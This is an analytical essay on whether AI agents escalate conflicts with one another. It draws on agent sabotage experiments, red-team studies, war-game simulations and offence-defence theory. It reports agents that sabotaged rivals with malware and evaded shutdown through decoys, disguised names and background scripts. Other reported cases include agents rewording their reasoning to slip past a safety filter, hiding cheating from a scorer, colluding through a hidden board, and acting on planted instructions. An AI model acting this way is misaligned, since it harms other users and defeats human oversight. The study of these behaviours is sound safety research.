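How often agents attack one another depends on how often they meet on a shared system, how often their tasks clash when they meet, and how often a clash leads to sabotage. Anthropic's experiment guaranteed a meeting and a clash in every run, so it measured only how often a clash leads to sabotage, and that rate was very high. If a large company's agents met other agents 10,000 times a day and resorted to sabotage whenever their tasks clashed, the company would have ten attacks a day if tasks clashed in one meeting in a thousand, but only one every hundred days if they clashed in one in a million. Anthropic doesn't estimate how often tasks clash, so its results can't be used to predict how often attacks will occur.

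The rate of sabotage probably depends on details of the set-up. The agents had enough power over the shared machine to lock each other out, which a cautious company would not give them. They also had no set channel for talking to one another, although Anthropic provided a shared forum in some of its other experiments. The agents that made peace did so by attaching notes to their code changes and leaving text files on the machine. The lack of a channel matters because, as in the earlier worked example, an agent with a good peaceful alternative has much less to gain from an attack. Anthropic doesn't report a version of the test with a forum or with more limited permissions, so we don't know how much of the fighting either would have prevented.

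All the agents were also Claude models, and in any one run they were copies of the same model. Other parts of the study found that copies tend to make the same choice in the same situation. That could prolong a fight if all three agents keep retaliating, or make peace easy if they all become willing to stop at the same point. Copies of Claude also don't always fight when their interests differ. In a pricing game in the same study, competing sellers began to collude almost immediately. The experiment did not test how Claude would fare against another developer's agent, with different habits and a different owner.

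Another reason for caution about the 98 per cent is that a model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it otherwise would. According to its system card, Mythos 5 is somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it may be in a test. Anthropic artificially reduced this awareness in its standard safety evaluations and saw no dramatic change in behaviour, which is reassuring, but the 98 per cent comes from a different test.

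The sabotage was still real. Ordinary models with an ordinary programming job, and no instruction to harm anyone, wrote malware against other agents. Anthropic doesn't say how many runs included self-replicating malware, the most alarming detail of the experiment, so it may have appeared in most of the fights or only a few.

### A clash that nobody planned

Anthropic writes that behaviour it had seen in real-world deployment inspired the test, but doesn't say what the behaviour was. The most likely candidate is an episode in the Mythos 5 system card, published two months earlier, though the connection is an inference.

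Anthropic's automated monitoring, which covers most of its internal use of its models, found a single case of what the company called a "multiagent turf war" among Mythos 5 agents. The agents were working on maths problems, and the software that launched them sometimes put several in the same folder by mistake, so they had to share files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could make. Many shut down the agents they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, using disguised names, decoys and background scripts. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and shutting them down, so they changed their vocabulary to get past it.

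This small episode is better evidence than the experiment in one respect, because nobody arranged it. The agents were working on maths problems that didn't conflict, so all of them could have succeeded. They got in each other's way only because they shared limited resources, which is roughly what the theory of instrumental goals would predict. The first premise, that agents with incompatible tasks will meet, is therefore too narrow. Agents with compatible tasks may also come into conflict when they share a limited resource, and that situation is much more common.

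The imaginary filter is worrying for a different reason. The agents misdiagnosed a problem with other agents and ended up trying to evade human oversight. The agents at Hugging Face made a similar mistake when they hid their cheating from a scorer that did not exist.

Still, this is one case, and it involved copies of one model inside one company, using software that Anthropic describes as slightly broken. The monitored traffic included test runs as well as everyday work, so it may not have been deployment in the usual sense. Anthropic puts such clashes among the rarest behaviours it found, occurring in fewer than one in ten thousand of the model's responses. But presumably most of those responses came from agents with no other agent nearby, so the figure is a poor guide to how often agents fight when they share a workspace.

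In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of the next version, Mythos 5.1, had found no overtly malicious actions. The turf wars may still have continued, because Anthropic evidently doesn't count them as overtly malicious. The June system card also reported no overtly malicious actions, directly after describing the agents that killed one another's processes.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

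In many other cases of agents doing damage, a person provoked them. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. The agents used OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own machine and could talk to people, and in most cases to other agents, on a chat server. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. This setup was looser than OpenClaw's own guidance, under which agents are not meant to serve several people at once.

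The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches, and the attacker was usually a researcher. An agent called Ash promised to keep a researcher's secret. Under pressure to delete the email that mentioned it, Ash wiped its own email program instead, but the email remained in the online mailbox. Ash also gave a list of 124 emails to someone other than its owner. When a researcher posed as its owner, Ash noticed the deception in a channel where it already knew the account. In a new private channel, it missed the deception and deleted its own memory files on request.

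The case that comes closest to one agent attacking others also began with a person. In *Agents of chaos*, a blog post about the study, Torrielli describes how a researcher planted instructions in a document that an agent had come to rely on, including one to try to shut down other agents. The agent followed the instructions and shared the document with the other agents. This is a serious weakness, but it isn't evidence that agents attack each other on their own. It resembles the scenario that the SIPRI researchers called highly likely, in which outsiders hijack the exchanges between agents.

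Another episode shows how such incidents can be misread. Two agents appeared to be stuck in an endless exchange of messages, and their owner panicked and took one of them down. In fact, a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going. The team then deliberately tried to produce a real loop, but the agents ended the exchange themselves after about an hour. During that exchange, they designed a procedure for coordinating with each other.

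At least one hostile act seems to have come from an agent without prompting from the researchers. After Ash posted its version of the email affair on Moltbook, an agent from outside the laboratory put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The charge was false, since the researcher who owned the secret had approved the deletion, and the listing had no consequences.

The agents also protected themselves and each other. Shapira and colleagues classify four of their sixteen cases as defensive. Agents recognised attempts to manipulate them and refused requests that looked openly suspicious, such as one for their configuration files. Doug, one of the two Claude agents, had learned to download research papers and taught the other, Mira, when a researcher asked it to. The instructions failed at first because the two machines were different, but the agents worked out the differences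 together. The agents rarely acted on their own initiative. Even when their owners told them to work independently, they tended to ask for detailed instructions.

Shapira and colleagues looked for weaknesses and did not try to estimate how often any of them would occur. Their study is good evidence about what people can get agents to do, but much weaker evidence about what agents do to one another.

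People can also use one model to attack another. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can persuade other models to ignore their safeguards. But as Financial Express points out, researchers had instructed the reasoning models to act as adversaries.

### Towns where arson was an option

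Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* (2026) reports far more violence than any of these studies. The company simulated five towns of ten agents each, all with the same rules against theft, violence, arson and deception. The agents had to earn energy to stay alive. Four towns used one model each, and the fifth used a mixture.

Over 15 days, the agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 crimes. Those running on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast committed 183 in about four days before their town ended, nearly the same daily rate. The mixed town reached 352 crimes and levelled off once seven of its ten agents had died. GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes, but they failed to keep themselves alive and all died within a week. Claude Sonnet 4.6's town had no crime, although the Claude agents in the mixed town did commit some.

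These numbers are weak evidence of whether agents would attack each other in earnest. The simulation offered punching, intimidation and arson as ready-made actions, alongside hugging and waving. A model offered arson as an action has some reason to think it is part of the game, even if the rules forbid it, and nobody outside the game is harmed. Choosing from a menu also takes no skill, so the towns don't test agents' ability to attack. The figures come from a single run that Emergence AI considers representative, though the company says that the numbers varied between runs and that it makes no causal claims about the models. The most interesting result is that the Claude agents behaved differently alongside other models, which deserves a proper test because Anthropic's experiment included only copies of the same model.

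Sonnet 4.6, whose agents had a perfect record in the towns, was one of the two worst models in Anthropic's experiment. The other was Opus 4.6, the model behind Doug and Mira, who helped each other download papers. A model seems to have no fixed level of aggression that a tester can measure once and rely on. Its agents' behavior depends largely on whether their tasks clash, what powers they have, and whether they can talk.

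Training also affects how agents treat one another. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which models run competing businesses, Claude began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. Anderson reports that Anthropic blamed this training, together with some business-specific training, and that the behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which was trained without either. Anderson also argues that current evaluations fail to measure how groups of agents tend to behave. Anthropic includes some multi-agent tests in the Mythos 5 system card, but lists them under capabilities, not in the alignment assessment.

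### Outside the laboratory

The clash over maths problems is the closest thing to a fight between agents in ordinary use, and it happened inside the company that made them. In the better-known incidents, the agents' victims were people and companies, such as Hugging Face or the stranger on the gym's waitlist. Where those incidents involved several agents, the agents helped one another. According to Anderson, the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident set up a hidden message board and used methods that other agents had posted there. Claude models also broke into real systems during security tests, but Anthropic found in September 2026 that each incident involved a single copy that did not try to coordinate with other agents.

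There appears to be no documented case of agents with different owners sabotaging each other on a live system, as they do in the delivery example. There also seems to be no documented case of a fight between agents harming bystanders, which is the main concern of the conflict version of the warning.

The lack of such cases is only mildly reassuring, because few people are in a position to notice them. Anthropic found its one example by searching most of its own internal traffic. Krell told TechRadar that most corporate security teams don't yet collect data on how agents interact. Krell works for a company that sells security services, but the claim is plausible. If a business's agents kept shutting each other down, its staff might notice only an unreliable server and restart it.

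## When does a clash between agents escalate, and when does it settle?

The two agents in the delivery example could both have finished their work without fighting if the clean-up agent had moved the old entries to an archive where the record-keeping agent could find them. Countries also go to war when an agreement would have left each of them better off, and political scientists have long asked why. Their answers help in judging the third premise of the warning, that clashes between agents will escalate instead of settling.

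### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one party's defensive steps look like threats to another and provoke a response. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet that strong could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a large navy before the First World War, Britain saw it as purely offensive and overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to the British fleet.

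Jervis contrasts this with a householder who puts bars on the windows, which alarms only burglars. Making a backup is like putting up bars, because it protects an agent's work without stopping anyone else's. Locking another agent's account is more like building a navy. Many of the steps Claude agents took in Anthropic's experiment protected one agent's work only by destroying another's. For example, agents ran scripts that kept shutting down rival programs.

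Jervis's theory is about states, which have no authority above them to enforce agreements. Agents inside one company have an administrator above them who can restore accounts and take away permissions. The theory fits agents from different companies better, but there is almost no evidence yet about how those agents behave towards each other.

### A game for two agents

Jervis illustrates the problem with the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays in position, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will go after the rabbit.

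Two agents that share a system can be in the same position. Each has to choose between waiting and striking, which means disabling the other, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are the payoffs to the agent that is choosing:

| | The other agent waits | The other agent strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Strike | 2 | 1 |

Let q be the probability that the other agent strikes. The expected payoff is 2(1 − q) + q, or 2 − q, for striking and 3(1 − q), or 3 − 3q, for waiting. Striking is better when q is greater than 1/2. So an agent that likes peace best will still strike if it thinks the other is more likely than not to strike.

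Suppose striking first brings a bigger advantage, so that an agent that strikes alone gets 2.8 instead of 2. Peace is still the best outcome for both agents, but striking is now better whenever q is greater than 1/6.

The lower threshold makes suspicion much more dangerous. Suppose each agent believes that one in five of the agents it meets is hostile and will strike no matter what. It waits if the threshold is 1/2 but strikes if the threshold is 1/6. If two agents that aren't hostile both reason this way and strike, each gets 1 instead of 3 and now has evidence that the other is hostile.

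The calculation also suggests that good backups could make agents less inclined to strike first. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that states able to survive an attack can wait and see. If backups raise the payoff for an agent that is struck while waiting from 0 to 0.8, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 5/6 in the original game, and from 1/6 to 1/2 in the game with the bigger first-strike advantage.

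This all assumes that both agents can get what they want. In Anthropic's experiment they couldn't, because only one of the three languages could win. If striking alone has a payoff of 4, and q is the probability that the other agent strikes, then striking has an expected payoff of 4 − 3q, which is always 1 more than waiting. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance doesn't help in a single meeting, because an agent does better by striking even if it is certain that the other will wait. The accidental clash over maths problems was closer to the Stag Hunt, since every agent there could have succeeded. Better information might have prevented that clash, but probably not the one over languages.

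### Why the agents might not make a deal

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational parties would fight when both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose two agents want the same server capacity, which is worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, and each would lose work worth 20 by fighting. Each can expect 30 on average from a fight, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 30.

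One of Fearon's explanations is private information. If both agents think they have an 80 per cent chance of winning, each expects 60 from a fight, and no division of 100 can give both that much. They could correct the mistake by showing each other what they can do, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal.

Agents often know very little about each other. In the delivery example, neither agent knew the other's task, permissions or persistence. Some of this should be easier to fix between agents than between states, since an agent's instructions often aren't secret and it could share them. But when agents are competing for capacity, any of them can easily claim that its owner marked its job as urgent, whether or not it's true.

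Fearon's other main explanation is that the parties can't make binding promises. Even if they agree on who would win, a deal can fail because one of them would later gain by breaking it and nobody could enforce it. A large first-strike advantage makes a promise not to strike hard to believe. A coming shift in power causes the same problem. If an agent will receive wider permissions tomorrow, it can't credibly promise not to use them, so its rival has a reason to act before then.

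Jervis points out that governments cannot bind their successors. Software agents may be even less able to make lasting commitments. An agent that agrees to a truce on Monday may restart on Tuesday with no memory of it, and its owner can give it new instructions or replace the model at any time.

Fearon also considered disputes over indivisible things, but he thought the parties could usually still reach a settlement by paying compensation or drawing lots. The three agents that wanted to rewrite one program had a dispute of this kind. The Mythos 5 agents' performance contest was a similar solution, except that one agent had influenced the rules.

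### How agents differ from states

Agents can exchange many moves in the time a diplomat needs to read one message. This speed leaves them less time to find out whether the other side is hostile before responding, though it doesn't change the payoffs. It can also help settle a clash, because agents can negotiate as quickly as they can fight.

An agent may not know whom it is fighting. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, some agents disguised their programs. When agents do this, an agent can retaliate against the wrong party, and a truce offers little assurance because nobody can be sure who made it.

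If two copies of the same model are certain to make the same choice, they get 3 each if they wait and 1 each if they don't, so both should wait. In practice, copies don't reliably do this. When Anthropic had copies of Claude play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which badly reduced their rewards.

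Reputation is one of the main reasons people keep their word. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose an agent that strikes will face a hostile partner in every later meeting. It gains 1 now (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 in each later meeting (1 instead of 3). If the probability of another meeting is always at least 1/3, the expected losses at least equal the gain, so striking has no net benefit. But this works only if the other agent remembers the strike and can recognise who was responsible. Anthropic writes that agents today have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

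Software also has an advantage over states, because programs can show each other their code. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it moves. Suppose both players submit a program that waits if the other program is identical to it and strikes otherwise. Both programs wait, and each player gets 3. A player who submits any other program gets at most 1, because the opponent's program will strike. Neither player can gain by switching, so restraint is stable even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

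Today's agents are a long way from meeting the conditions for this result. Tennenholtz's simple program would start a fight if the other's code contained one extra space. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers and on its instructions, and another agent could not predict that behaviour by reading them. Nor could it easily verify that the code it read was the code actually running. In a more realistic version, both agents might give up the right to disable accounts, with the server's list of permissions as proof. Jervis notes that in the prisoner's dilemma, each side would willingly give up the ability to betray the other if the other gave it up too.

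### The flash crash

The flash crash of 2010, which the SIPRI researchers cited as a precedent, shows how a fast interaction between programs can escalate and how it can be stopped. On 6 May, US share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly, according to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, an official report by US market regulators.

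At 2:32 p.m., an investment fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell a number equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them with one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The price fell 1.7 per cent in about the same time.

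The selling program made this worse because it responded to volume. For every 10,000 contracts the trading programs traded among themselves, it aimed to sell another 900, even if no new buyer had appeared. The high-frequency traders seem to have behaved much as they had on the previous three days, so the fall accelerated without any program becoming more aggressive. Clashes between agents could also get worse in this way, even if no agent decides to escalate.

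At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33, according to the official report as quoted by Mother Jones (2010). The pause ended the fall before anyone had worked out the cause. The fund's program, which had started the fall, kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising.

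This is encouraging, but the exchange had two advantages. All trading in that contract went through it, so it could stop everybody at once, and low prices attract buyers. Agents fighting across several companies' systems have no common exchange to stop them, and damage to an account doesn't attract anyone to repair it. The pause also covered only the futures contract, while a second shortage of buyers was developing in individual shares at about the same time. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later found the safeguard had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after a major news event.

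AI developers have something similar in the "circuit breakers" SIPRI describes, which call in a person when an agent crosses a set threshold. But these typically monitor a single company's agents, and in 2025 no framework required or enabled developers to test how their agents would interact with other developers' agents.

### Language models in war games

Researchers have studied escalation more directly by asking language models to play national leaders in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models, all now obsolete, ten times in each of three scenarios. In each run, copies of one model led eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, the agents chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike.

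All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly later. They built up their armed forces in every scenario, although they could have disarmed. Nuclear strikes were rare, making up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched any. The rate was about 7 per cent for GPT-4-Base, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. In one case, GPT-3.5 ordered a full nuclear attack on a neighbour to remove the threat from the neighbour's new nuclear weapons, the same reason for striking first as in the two-agent game.

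Rivera and colleagues presented this as a proof of concept, and a partial repeat suggests that the results depend heavily on the instructions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reran the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Adding fewer than 50 words that asked the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear strikes. Making the model's output less random reduced the score by up to 48 per cent. The study tested only one model, and the countries still escalated somewhat by the final day.

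The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be just a threat, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. In 329 turns, the models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minor one to surrender.

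Both of Fearon's problems appear in Payne's games. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but when they were higher it usually went further than it had announced. The game also sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more severe one, and only the side that had chosen the action was told. Claude, playing one of the leaders, thought such an accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, since the opponent would see both as part of one plan.

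Deadlines also seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all of them. When there was a deadline, it won 75 per cent of the time, and its median peak escalation level rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ended at 1,000. This fits the argument about reputation, because restraint brings no later benefit once there are no more turns. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the scenarios might explain some of the change.

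The rules of these games make the lack of concessions much less surprising. In each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so the games had no equivalent of the 3 that both agents get for waiting. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the game linked aggression with winning and forced some of the escalation. This is a strong objection, since two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened because the accident rule made GPT-5.2's chosen action more severe, although the choices were already extreme.

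*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers some evidence that escalation depends more on how the game is set up than on which model plays it. League and Dawson put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute and let them write their own moves. The players avoided war, and they avoided it again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Then League and Dawson gave that side an explicit goal, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear war followed. They ran each version only a few times and say they can't separate the effect of the goal from that of the model. But the result fits Anthropic's experiment, where each agent also had an explicit goal.

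The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to single questions about nuclear policy, so nothing happened in response to a model's choice. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 per cent of the time. For GLM-4.7, which had the highest rate, nearly all of these choices were threats. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. A single game may therefore be weak evidence of what the same model would do next time.

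Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who study nuclear policy, think people misread these results. In their view, games between models show how models behave, but very little about how people would handle a crisis. They suggest in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that models escalate because the published writing they learn from contains much more about threats and deterrence than about backing down.

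If that is the reason, the habit might not carry over to a dispute about a server, where a model would draw on different material. Deployed agents also don't have the option of a nuclear strike, and they can usually stop and ask someone. The war games are therefore poor evidence of how often deployed agents would escalate, but they are more useful for showing that small changes in goals, deadlines and instructions can make a restrained model aggressive.

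### What makes a settlement likelier

Agents might settle more often if they had a way to talk to each other, a shared rule about who owns what, an arbiter, or a habit of asking a person. No experiment appears to have compared fights like the one between Anthropic's three agents with and without one of these, so the evidence for each is indirect.

The case for letting agents communicate is clearest when they want to coordinate but can't. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automated requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. The agents would all have done better by taking turns. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on their instructions and motives. Talking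 didn't stop the copies of Claude from betraying one another in the prisoner's dilemma, and Payne's models used their announcements to mislead. In the two-agent game, a message helps only if it is believable enough to lower q.

A rule about ownership can prevent a clash. If both companies in the delivery example had agreed that whoever runs the tracking system decides how long to keep entries, neither agent would have had a reason to lock the other out. Anthropic saw an informal version of this when it had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files and abandoned most of their changes because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, but mainly by keeping to their own files and hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still completed most of their changes.

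Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were also the worst at ending fights over the three languages, so the same weakness may explain both results. But the agents building the game had a common goal, and nobody imposed an ownership rule on them.

When Anthropic had 45 agents search for flaws in software, a separate agent acted as arbiter and decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. But the agents weren't rivals, and Anthropic doesn't describe a version without the arbiter, so we can learn little from this about disputes. In the game-building test, telling the agents to take their assignments from one "CEO" agent made little difference. Fearon's account suggests that an arbiter needs the power to enforce its decisions, for instance by changing permissions. If it can only announce who is right, the losing agent can still go back on its promise.

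Asking a person is the simplest of these remedies. In many of the truces between Claude agents, they asked for someone to step in, but only after they had sabotaged one another. Elbaum and Panter's result suggests that a short instruction could make agents stop and think earlier, though the result comes from a war game and a small model.

The agent also has to accept the answer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this. The results were more reassuring in shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, which are closer to ordinary work. Most models nearly always obeyed a stop request they could verify. But when the agents belong to different companies, each will ask its own owner, and the owners may give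 opposite answers.

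## Does automated attack outpace automated defence?

An agent that stops to ask its owner loses time to an attacker that doesn't. The fourth premise of the warning is that attack will outpace defence, or that the contest will push people to hand over decisions. The first half concerns the offence-defence balance, which is how the resources needed to attack a system compare with those needed to protect it. A balance that favours attackers also worsens the security dilemma, because waiting becomes riskier.

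### What happens when both sides spend more

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones measured the balance between attack and defence as a ratio. If a state has to spend $3 million to defeat one that has spent $1 million on defence, the balance is 3 to 1. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) object that the ratio can change when both sides spend more. A wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go around the shorter wall.

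They apply this idea to software. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities, and an attacker and a defender each find 10 independently. The defender has a one in ten chance of having found any particular vulnerability on the attacker's list, so the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender doesn't know about. In general, if the program has N vulnerabilities, the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have A × (N − D)/N usable ones.

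| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

More searching helps the attacker until each side has found half the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. Better tools have the same effect as more spending, so in this model AI would favour attackers first and defenders later.

The model assumes the two searches are independent and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. If both sides use similar AI tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the table shows. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that the short-term effect of automation was ambiguous. They thought automation would decisively favour defenders in the long term if defenders' tools could find most flaws in their systems faster than programmers introduced new ones.

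The model also assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, an assumption that matters much more now than it did in 2019. If each side finds 70 flaws but the defender fixes only 20, the attacker has 56 usable flaws instead of 21. Some defenders won't find or fix anything. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the hopeful long-term result depends on companies investing in defence.

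### The exposure window

Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. They then build an exploit while users install the fix. If the fix takes 20 days to reach everyone and the exploit takes 30 days to build, nobody is exposed. If AI cuts the building time to one day, some systems are open to attack for 19 days, even though the defenders are no slower than before.

Once attackers can build an exploit in a day, further speed helps them much less, and how long computers stay exposed depends mostly on how fast people install fixes. Suppose 1,000 computers install a fix at an even rate over 20 days. If an exploit is ready after one day, 950 computers are still open to attack, and the time they stay open adds up to 9,025 computer-days of exposure. Having the exploit ready after an hour raises that by only about 10 per cent. If the exploit still takes a day but the defenders finish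 in 10 days instead of 20, exposure falls by 55 per cent.

The time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation varies widely. According to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck found that the median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A company that installed every fix within 20 days would have been ahead of the first known attack in at least half of those cases. But in one case, somebody tried to exploit a flaw 1 hour and 40 minutes after it appeared in the US national database. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that about 29 per cent of the flaws first exploited in 2025 were exploited on or before the day they were published. Installing fixes faster can't help much against those attacks, because they may come before a fix exists.

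Somebody also has to write the fix. Mynavi News' *AnthropicのAI「Claude Mythos」、1カ月で1万件超の脆弱性発見 修正作業追いつかず* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, and that some volunteer developers asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

### Programs that fought programs

Programs have fought one another on the internet for more than twenty years, without any AI. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix 26 days earlier, but hundreds of thousands of computers still didn't have it. A week later, an unknown author who apparently meant to help released a second worm, Welchia, which got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. But Welchia also searched for new machines so aggressively that it clogged networks and disrupted Air Canada's check-in system and the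 US Navy's internal network.

The second case involved cheap internet-connected devices such as cameras and home routers. In 2016, the Mirai malware took over large numbers of them by trying factory-set passwords, and its operators used them to knock websites offline. Another program, Hajime, entered the same kinds of devices and closed the routes that Mirai used. It displayed a message saying that its author was a "white hat", a hacker with good intentions. The security company Symantec noted in 2017 that the protection disappeared whenever a device restarted, so the two programs could repeatedly compete for the same devices. Hajime's author also controlled a huge network of other people's devices and could have used it to attack at any time.

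Welchia and Hajime did not lead to the spiral that the conflict version of the warning predicts. Neither became more aggressive in response to resistance, because neither could change its own methods. An AI agent can, so these cases are better evidence about side effects than about escalation. They show that a program can do harm while it defends machines, especially if nobody has asked the owners.

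DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested a more capable kind of automation in its Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016. Seven programs had to find flaws in unfamiliar software, repair their own copies and attack their rivals' copies, with no human help. The winner, Mayhem, partly broke down during the contest but kept its lead. The scoring penalised repairs that slowed the software or stopped it working, so a program sometimes did better by leaving a flaw unrepaired. The contest was an automated arms race, but it took place on an isolated network with purpose-built software, a referee and a fixed end. Mayhem then competed against human teams at a hacking convention and finished last.

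DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, dropped the attacks and rewarded only finding and fixing flaws in widely used software. In the final, the teams' AI systems found 54 planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. This is encouraging for defenders, because the systems fixed most of what they found. Outside a contest, however, a developer must also accept each fix, and perhaps millions of people must install it.

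### Far more flaws, somewhat more attacks

By mid-November 2026, the organisations that catalogue software flaws had recorded more than 100,000 since January, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Attackers had exploited about 1.4 per cent of the recorded flaws, a share that Clubic describes as stable. Most of these flaws were presumably already in the software, so the increase partly reflects the discovery of existing risks.

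A stable share of a growing total still means more exploited flaws. Three organisations count them in different ways, and all three counts had already passed their totals for 2025:

| Who counted | Exploited flaws, all of 2025 | Exploited flaws, 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 884 | 1,363 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 245 | 283 |
| Google | 127 | 141 (January to August) |

The CISA figures come from NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026), which notes that evidence of attacks often surfaces months later, so the 2026 numbers may still rise. The Google figures come from Greig (2026), in *Google*. Google's researchers attribute the increase to attackers rapidly building exploits for high-risk flaws, rather than to a surge in flaws only they knew about. They think studying published fixes with AI may be easier for attackers than looking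 for new flaws, which would make the exposure window matter more than secret discoveries.

Flaws that AI finds don't seem especially likely to end up in attacks. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 per cent. A VulnCheck researcher said in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) that AI was so far helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them.

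### Finding is fast and fixing is slow

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders early access to its Mythos models. By November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Its public list covered 7,349 of them and marked 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

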